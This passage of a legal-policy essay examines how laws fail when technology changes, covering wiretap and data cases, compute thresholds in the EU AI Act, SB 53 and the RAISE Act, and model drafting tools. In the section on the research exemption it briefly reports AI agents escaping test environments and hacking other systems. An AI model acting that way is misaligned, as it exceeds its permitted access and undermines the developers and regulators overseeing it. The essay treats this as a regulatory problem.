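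The test shares a weakness with Fuller's way of reading rules, because someone has to say what the harm was and can steer the result by doing so. The official did this by claiming that the War Powers Resolution exists to keep American troops safe. One can check such a claim against the statute's stated purpose, which that resolution includes. If a statute doesn't state its purpose, one can look at the cases the rule plainly covered when it was written and ask what was bad about them.

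A judge also can't use the test to decide what a word means. The man in *McBoyle* who moved a stolen airplane did the same harm as a car thief, but the justices were still right to reverse his conviction because the law hadn't given fair warning that it covered airplanes.

### The seven cases

The last column of the table gives the time from the first ruling, use or lawsuit to the decision or statute that restored a limit. Because the start and end events vary, the figures are only roughly comparable.

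| Case | Old rule | Proxy | Claimant | Decider | Replacement safeguard | Years until correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Telephone wiretaps** | Warrant for searches | Physical entry | Federal government | Supreme Court, then the Justice Department | 1934 ban on intercepting and divulging calls, which the department read narrowly | 39 (1928–1967) |
| **Internet and phone data** | Warrant for private information | Giving data to a company, as a sign of not minding who sees it | NSA and police | A secret court for bulk records; ordinary courts for the rest | Limits on database searches; court orders that need less than probable cause | 14 for bulk call records (2001–2015); 24 for email (1986–2010), in four states |
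| **Armed drones** | 60-day limit on hostilities | Exchange of fire, or danger to US forces | The president's administration | Its own lawyers | None | None yet, 15 years after Libya |
| **Ride-hailing and home-rental apps** | Licences; employees' rights | Owning the cars and setting the hours | Uber and Airbnb | Courts; in California, finally the voters | In California, minimum pay and accident insurance | Uber: 3 in the EU (2014–2017), 5 in Britain (2016–2021) |
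| **Crypto-tokens** | Disclosure by sellers of securities | Profits that depend on a promoter's work | Token sellers and exchanges | Courts; since 2025 mainly the SEC | Reserves for stablecoins; shorter disclosures, so far only proposed, for other tokens | 2 for Telegram (2018–2020) |
| **Chatbots and hiring software** | Liability for false statements and discrimination | A human author or decision-maker | Companies that make or use the software | Courts | None where a rule requires intent | 2 for the airline (2022–2024); others still open |
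| **Military and surveillance AI** | Warrant for private data; human judgment over force | The government demanding data, not buying it; the cost of human readers | The Pentagon | Mostly the Pentagon | None in law | None yet, 5 years after an agency disclosed its purchases |

*Olmstead* took the longest to correct, although its judges were the most independent deciders in these cases. Nine judges heard both sides in public and published their reasons, and the decision stood for 39 years. So a novelty argument can last even when the person making it is not the judge. *Olmstead* may have lasted longer than the other decisions because the people harmed could not see the harm. Barcelona's taxi drivers knew about Uber, and Jake Moffatt knew exactly how much he had lost. Almost nobody knew that the FBI was listening, so few people could bring the next case. The boat strikes are a partial exception,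 because they are widely known and still continue. Courts have never enforced the War Powers Resolution, and the people killed have no representation in Congress.

The dispute over phone data has obscured an occasion when the government was right. The 1978 law on intelligence wiretaps had come to cover foreigners abroad only because their messages took a new route, and that change did no extra harm to Americans. Congress rewrote the law around the target's location, much as Douglas had dropped the old rule that landowners own the sky above their land. But the Causbys kept a claim for the harm that remained, whereas Americans who talk to foreign targets have no individual warrant to protect them.

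In the dispute over crypto, the industry used much the same argument for Bitcoin and Telegram, though their situations were opposite. Bitcoin has no issuer with anything to disclose, so the harm that disclosure rules address did shrink, and the argument is valid even though the people making it stood to get rich. The harm had not shrunk for Telegram, so the argument was not valid there. A reader who judged the argument by who was making it would have been wrong about one of the two.

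Tornado Cash, a program that hides where crypto payments come from, is a harder case. Money laundering does as much harm through software as through a bank, and nothing replaced the sanctions on the program, so the users who challenged them fail the test. But they still deserved to win in court, since a program without an owner is hardly "property". The judges correctly answered what Crootof and Ard call the application question (whether the law covers the program) and left the normative one (whether it should) to Congress, which has not closed the gap.

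The test works badly for California's Proposition 22. The outcome looks respectable on both questions, because voters decided, not Uber, and the measure replaced some of what drivers lost. But the companies that wanted the exemption far outspent their opponents. Asking who decided is not enough if the claimant can buy most of the advertising, so one also has to ask who wrote the new rule and how hard it is to undo.

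Defamation by chatbot shows a different flaw. Under the test, the actual malice rule looks like a failed proxy, because a false accusation can do just as much damage when no person wrote it. But requiring public figures to prove that a speaker knew a statement was false, or was reckless about its truth, also protects people who criticise the powerful from being sued into silence. Applying the test means assuming that a rule addresses one harm, but this rule addresses two. Whether an AI company needs that protection as much as a newspaper does is an open question that can't be settled by the test.

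The Pentagon's row is odd because the most important limit, the cost of human readers, was never part of a rule. The test can identify this as the limit that failed, but it can't determine how low the cost had to fall before the old permission became harmful. Kerr has the same problem with the precision of location records. Since no particular price marks that point, a limit based on cost would be arbitrary, and a limit on the analysis itself would be easier to defend.

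## Writing AI rules that survive changes in technology

The novelty argument does most damage when a rule's wording no longer matches the harm it was meant to prevent. Lawmakers writing AI rules can try to prevent that mismatch, or at least make it easier to fix. First they have to decide whether AI needs its own rules.

### General law first

Dickinson thinks new technologies rarely fall outside existing rules. He argues that technologies from the printing press to comic books have frightened people, and that the special laws that followed usually aged badly, while the general law of injuries, contracts and deception kept working. A modern example of a practice that existing law covers is "dark patterns", website designs that trick people into paying or consenting. American law already forbids misleading consumers by any method, so a special statute against dark patterns repeats an existing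 ban.

One of his main reasons is that lawmakers know too little. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that the knowledge needed to regulate well is scattered among millions of people, and that some of it doesn't exist until those people make choices. Scientists have studied alcohol for a century and still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, so he doubts that legislators can weigh the harms and benefits of generative AI. He also expects large companies to shape any special law. In 2018 California's legislators rushed through a privacy act to avoid a ballot measure, and industry lobbyists helped soften the act. In its own assessment, the state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the costs.

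He therefore advises lawmakers to prefer general rules, accept how little they know, let courts adapt the law case by case, and allow new technology until it demonstrably causes harm.

His main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. Congress passed it in 1986 with spies and skilled intruders in mind. In 1996 it extended the act to any computer used in interstate commerce, which now means almost anything connected to the internet. The act also punishes a person who "exceeds authorized access". Once office computers were common, employers and prosecutors could read those words to cover an employee who checked social media against company policy.

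The Supreme Court narrowed the phrase in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), by six votes to three. A police officer had used a database he was allowed to search for work to look up a licence plate for private reasons. The majority held that the act covers people who get information they have no right to get, but not people who misuse information they are allowed to see. It warned that the government's reading would make it a crime even to embellish an online dating profile.

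The example only partly supports Dickinson, because the words that caused the trouble were general. The act defines a computer as nearly any high-speed device that processes data. An appeals court read that definition to include every mobile phone and iPod, as the law professor Paul Ohm noted in Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010). "Authorized" access is an open standard, much like the old law of trespass. Courts took 25 years to settle what it meant, though they did so without a new statute, as Dickinson would have wished.

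Congress also couldn't have left hacking to the courts, because American federal courts can't create crimes. The *McBoyle* case, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat a stolen airplane as a stolen vehicle, shows why they shouldn't stretch existing criminal laws either.

Letting courts adapt the law depends on injured people knowing enough to sue. Most targets of the FBI's wiretaps didn't know enough, and Congress wrote the detailed rules that now protect them. As Brookings points out, Congress doesn't have to wait for the Supreme Court to say what the Fourth Amendment requires, and it can protect people beyond that minimum.

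Dickinson is more persuasive on which question to ask first. Before drafting an AI bill, a legislator should ask which general rule already covers the harm, and many bills would probably turn out to be unnecessary. The same advice would also disadvantage technology companies in some ways, since Dickinson criticises Section 230 for protecting online services but not offline businesses.

### Neutral bans and specific permissions

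When the law does need to change, Dickinson wants the change to be "rare, modest, and general". Many lawmakers also prefer general wording, but it has drawbacks.

Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, tested the preference for technology-neutral law on laws about electronic signatures, secret communications and tools for cybercrime. He concluded that a law should avoid naming techniques only as far as people can still tell what it requires of them. Where neutrality and clarity conflict, he suggested mixing general and concrete rules and reviewing them periodically. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, pointed out that people who recommend neutrality mean different things by it. For example, some want a law to last, and others want it to treat old and new technology alike.

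The US Copyright Act of 1976 was meant to do both. It protects works in any medium "now known or later developed". The legal scholar Brad Greenberg argued in 2016 that this wording defeats its own aims. Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, sets out his four reasons:

- Congress can't predict what it will cost to apply an old rule to a technology nobody has imagined.
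- General words leave many doubtful cases at the edges, and Congress leaves them unresolved because it thinks the law needs no updating.
- Judges look at technical details anyway. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, but courts found different grounds for liability because the systems worked differently.
- Treating a new business like an old one can protect the old one from competition.

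Greenberg would list the technologies that copyright covers and let an expert agency decide whether a new one is equivalent to something on the list. A technology that wasn't equivalent could usually operate by paying a fee. Linford accepts most of Greenberg's criticism but rejects this solution, because every item on a list has unclear limits and courts would face disputes over many boundaries instead of one.

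Ohm argues against technology-neutral wording in surveillance law, where broad laws benefit the government. If a law names a technique, agencies that want to use a different one have to ask Congress, which can then debate it. Ohm calls this a "technology sunset" because the law expires when circumstances change rather than on a fixed date.

His example is the law on pen registers. The 1986 definition covered a device that was attached to a telephone line and identified the numbers dialled on it. In 2001 Congress replaced this with wording that covers all "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", and the secret surveillance court later approved the bulk collection of email records under it. Government lawyers would have struggled to justify that collection under the old definition, and might have had to ask Congress openly for the power.

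But the sunset protects people only if agencies are barred from doing what the law doesn't cover. The 1968 wiretap act was a ban, and it left email unprotected until 1986. The pen register law also bans the devices unless a court approves, so a method outside the old definition might have escaped that ban too.

Bans and permissions need different wording. A ban should describe the harm without naming a technique, because people can argue that a new technique falls outside a ban on specific ones. A permission should name the technique it allows, because people can argue that a general permission covers a new technique that resembles familiar ones, even if nobody approved it.

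*Limiting Reverse Searches in the Stored Communications Act* (Ohm, 2026) proposes a law that follows this pattern. It would ban "reverse searches", in which police ask a company to search all its users' data for unknown suspects. At first the only exception would be for geofence warrants, the kind police used in *Chatrie*. A judge would have to oversee the process, the crime would have to be serious, and the law would cap the number of people the company could identify. Google can no longer answer such warrants, so the exception may already be of little use. This doesn't harm privacy, because an outdated exception just allows less than it used to, whereas an outdated ban would leave people unprotected.

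Cooper (2026), in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, wants the same 1986 legislation to use more technology-neutral wording. The wiretap law limits the crimes for which agents may listen to a phone call, and it keeps illegally recorded calls out of court. Email has weaker protection on both points. Cooper and Ohm disagree less than they seem to, because Cooper wants to make safeguards more general and Ohm wants to make a permission more specific.

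### A line drawn in arithmetic

Several AI laws set thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, use a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶, to define a "frontier model". In California, a developer that releases such a model must publish a report on it, and the largest developers must also publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks.

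Compute is a convenient proxy for danger because developers can measure it and can estimate it before training starts, when no one yet knows what the model can do. When lawmakers chose these thresholds, more compute usually meant a more capable model.

The link weakens as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer needs about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same level of ability:

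| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operations needed to match today's 10²⁶ model** | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| **California and New York** | At the line | Not covered | Not covered |
| **EU** | Presumed risky | Presumed risky | Below the line |

The matching model would drop below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. If efficiency rose only threefold a year, it would still need 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, just above the EU's threshold but far below the American ones.

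Some of the best models already fall below American compute thresholds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Under SB 53, a developer does not have to report on a model below that threshold, however capable it is. Kaplan also said that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, so the figure is harder for outsiders to check than it looks.

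Meanwhile, more models are crossing the lines. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each line by the end of 2028. They assumed that computing power for AI would grow about fourfold a year, that developers would use 30 to 40 percent of it to train models for release, and that they would divide this training compute between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023.

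| Line | Public models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10²⁵** | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| **10²⁶** | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The EU act wouldn't apply to all of these, because some will be available only in places like China. The forecast may also be too high, because it starts from public estimates of training compute, and Kaplan says such estimates overstate the compute used to train Claude.

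A fixed threshold misses new models that are as capable as the ones it was written for, and it catches models that have fallen far behind the leaders. Which problem matters more depends on the harm the law targets. If the concern is what a model can do, the threshold should fall by a factor of about six each year, and it would soon cover universities and small start-ups. If the law is meant for the few developers at the frontier, the threshold should rise.

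Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But a company's duties would depend on its competitors' training runs, which may be secret. A model that could help someone make a weapon would also no longer be covered once someone trained a much bigger one.

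The EU's design handles these problems better than California's because its threshold only creates a presumption. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results and how many businesses use it. The Commission can also change the threshold. In California, a state department will recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but making them requires a new law. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, addressed one way around a threshold by also covering smaller models that developers trained on a frontier model's outputs, if the training cost more than $5 million.

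In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) recommend using technical proxies such as a model's size and compute sparingly. They argue that these properties are easy to measure but often poor guides to harm, and that a general-purpose model's uses have little else in common. The same model can write a children's story, draft a contract or help a landlord choose tenants. They would rather regulate the uses and their impact. This is good advice for hiring or lending, where someone makes a decision that a court can examine. It works less well for harm that occurs while a developer is still testing a model, before anyone has put it to use.

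### The research exemption

Laws written for AI also attract arguments that they don't cover new developments. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption applies to such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

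The act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model or system reaches the market. The lawyers have a reasonable case on this wording, since the agents were in a test. They also have a practical argument, because developers who fear penalties may test less or disclose less.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". This is defined as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, so a company can answer that it never planned such a trial. Its position is weaker if the agents ran on a version of a model that was already on sale. Commission guidelines from 2025 treat everything a developer builds from one large training run as the same model, so the exemption may have ended before the test began. Even exempt research must comply with other EU law, including rules on computer intrusion and data protection.

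The exemption uses release as a proxy for the moment when a model can affect the public. This was sensible for programs that sort images or answer questions, which can hardly hurt anyone until people outside the laboratory use them, but an agent with network access can do harm before release. On the previous section's test, only the proxy has failed and the harm remains, so the lawyers' argument is a good reason to reword the exemption. The new wording could protect testing as long as its effects stay within systems that the developer owns or has permission to use. Ordinary laboratory work would remain exempt, and a developer that lost control of a test would come under the act at that point.

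Companies can also dispute which part of a product a law covers. The AI Act gives different duties to the provider of a model and the provider of a system built on one. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews laws, standards and academic papers and finds the boundary between models and systems unclear. One of its examples is Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition system from up to three billion images. When regulators said that this violated people's privacy, Clearview replied that its algorithm was separate from its database and neutral in itself. It kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, though the paper attributes this mainly to differences in privacy law.

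One proposal defines a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, such as the interface. This would settle some disputes. For example, a separate program that blocks dangerous answers would belong to the system, so removing it would change the system but not the model.

### Banning something nobody has built

A law can also cover too much, especially if its authors are aiming at a technology that doesn't exist yet. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which hasn't become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and also systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. A November 2026 article in Reason makes its objection in the title, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*

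The ban is broad so that it can apply before a superintelligent system exists. If the danger is that people lose control of such a system, a ban that applies only once it exists would come too late. The ban therefore has to use a proxy, based on traits that officials can observe in today's systems and their near successors. But the closer those traits are to what ordinary coding tools already do, the more harmless work the ban would stop.

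How much overbreadth a law can tolerate depends on the law's consequences. If a reporting rule covers fifty models too many, fifty developers write reports that nobody needed. A criminal ban with the same flaw takes away products that people rely on and leaves prosecutors to choose whom to charge. Dickinson's warning about the hacking law applies more clearly to such a ban than to most AI bills.

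Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban is easier to defend because it targets an activity. But developers already use AI to write code for their next models, so the law would have to specify how much human involvement is enough. The Pentagon has left the same question open by requiring "appropriate" human judgment over weapons. Lawmakers could instead impose duties, such as outside testing and reports to a regulator, on developers of systems with the precursor traits, and ban only a much smaller group of systems.

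### Six drafting tools

This table lists six ways lawmakers can keep a rule serving its purpose as technology changes. All are already in use in some form.

| Tool | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Define the rule by its effect** | Illinois bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect | People may not know in advance what will satisfy it |
| **Put details in an annex that officials can update** | The EU's list of high-risk uses of AI | Officials can shorten the list as well as extend it |
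| **Treat a proxy as a rebuttable presumption** | The EU's 10²⁵ line | The regulator must be able to judge the rebuttals |
| **Set review dates** | California's yearly recommendations on its definitions | The legislature can ignore them |
| **State that using AI is no exemption** | Utah's 2024 law on generative AI | It doesn't help where a rule requires intent |
| **Put the burden on whoever claims a gap** | The EU's duty to document why a listed product is not high-risk | It is unfair in criminal law |

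A rule about effects can be hard to follow, especially for small companies, because it doesn't tell them what to install or avoid. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) describes a remedy in which the rule states the required result and then gives examples of technologies that achieve it. Similarly, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model mentions "self-supervision", the current way of training such models on huge amounts of text, but only as an example. A developer who trained an equally general model in some other way would still be covered.

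An annex is useful when the category is right and only the details change. The Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, defined AI by a list of techniques in an annex. Adding a technique to the list would have been easy, but the proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to write them during the negotiations. Annexes may also work less well in the United States, where Dickinson notes that agencies' rulemaking has become slow and vulnerable to lawsuits.

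Review dates are weaker than expiry dates, because a legislature can ignore a review. Congress let the NSA's authority to collect phone records expire in 2020, while the 180-day email rule, which had no expiry date, is still in the statute. But expiry dates suit permissions better than safeguards, because people lose protection if the legislature is too busy to renew a safeguard.

A clause about AI is useful against the claim that a machine acted on its own. Utah doesn't let a company defend itself against a consumer protection claim by saying that generative AI made the statement at issue. A California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would probably have failed at once under either law. A new administration also can't drop a statutory clause on its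 own, as it can a policy like the federal agencies' 2023 joint statement.

Such a clause doesn't supply a missing state of mind, so it wouldn't help a politician defamed by a chatbot. Lawmakers who want to change this have to specify whose knowledge counts.

Putting the burden of justification on whoever claims that a rule doesn't apply removes much of the advantage of delay. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a provider that thinks its product isn't high-risk, even though it falls under the annex, must record its reasons before selling it. Regulators can then ask to see them. Legislatures could ask the same of governments. If the War Powers Resolution had required a president to treat any reported military operation as hostilities until he had published legal reasons for thinking otherwise, the administration would have had to defend its reading in public before the boat strikes passed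 their 60th day. In criminal law the burden should stay with the prosecution, because people deserve fair warning of what is a crime.

### One surveillance rule, three versions

Suppose a legislature wants to stop agencies from tracking people through their phones without a judge's approval. The law could name the technique:

> **Specific version:** A government agency must obtain a warrant from a judge before requiring a telephone company to disclose which cell towers a person's phone has connected to.

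Or it could describe the result:

> **Neutral version:** A government agency may not obtain information about where a person has been, unless a judge has issued a warrant.

Then the technology changes three times. Phone apps start using satellite positioning to record users' locations, and data brokers sell the records. Agencies put up their own cameras to read number plates. Later, an AI model becomes able to work out people's movements from photographs, purchases and messages that an agency already holds.

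| Change | Specific version | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| **Brokers sell app data** | Not covered: no telephone company, no cell tower and no demand | Covered, because buying is a way of obtaining |
| **Cameras read number plates** | Not covered: no phone | Covered |
| **AI infers movements from stored data** | Not covered: no company discloses anything | Doubtful |

The specific version fails at the first change. The neutral version does better, but the word "obtain" is a weak point. A government lawyer could argue that the agency lawfully obtained the photographs and purchases long ago and is now only analysing them. The NSA once defended its phone records programme with a similarly narrow meaning of "collect".

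The neutral version is also much too broad. It would forbid a detective from asking a witness where the suspect was on Tuesday, or from watching the suspect's front door. A legislature that noticed this might drop the rule or add an exception for "ordinary investigation", which agencies would soon use to cover everything they did.

A third version keeps the neutral ban, chooses verbs that cover inference, and makes the exceptions narrow:

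The combined version would read: "A government agency may not find out where a person has been, whether by demanding, buying, recording or inferring the information, unless a judge has issued a warrant or one of these exceptions applies: (1) an officer sees the person without using a device that identifies or tracks people; (2) a witness describes what the witness saw; (3) someone's life is in danger, and the agency reports the search to a judge within two days; or (4) until the end of 2031, a camera compares number plates with a list of stolen cars and deletes all other readings at once. An agency that believes this rule does not cover a method must publish its reasons before using the method."

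This version covers all three changes. The first exception would not extend to an officer wearing glasses that recognise faces, although the officer could argue that police have always looked at people in the street. The fourth exception names its technique and has an expiry date, as Ohm advises. If plate readers become obsolete before 2031, the exception will go unused.

The combined version still has faults. It would apply to an agency that looks up somebody's old address in its own files, so it needs at least one more exception, and every interested agency will ask for another. The word "person" is also open to argument. The first step of a geofence search gives the police a list of phones without names, and a lawyer could argue that the police haven't yet found out where any person has been. Writing "a person, named or unnamed" would cover the geofence search, but it might also require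 a warrant before a city could count the cars on a bridge.
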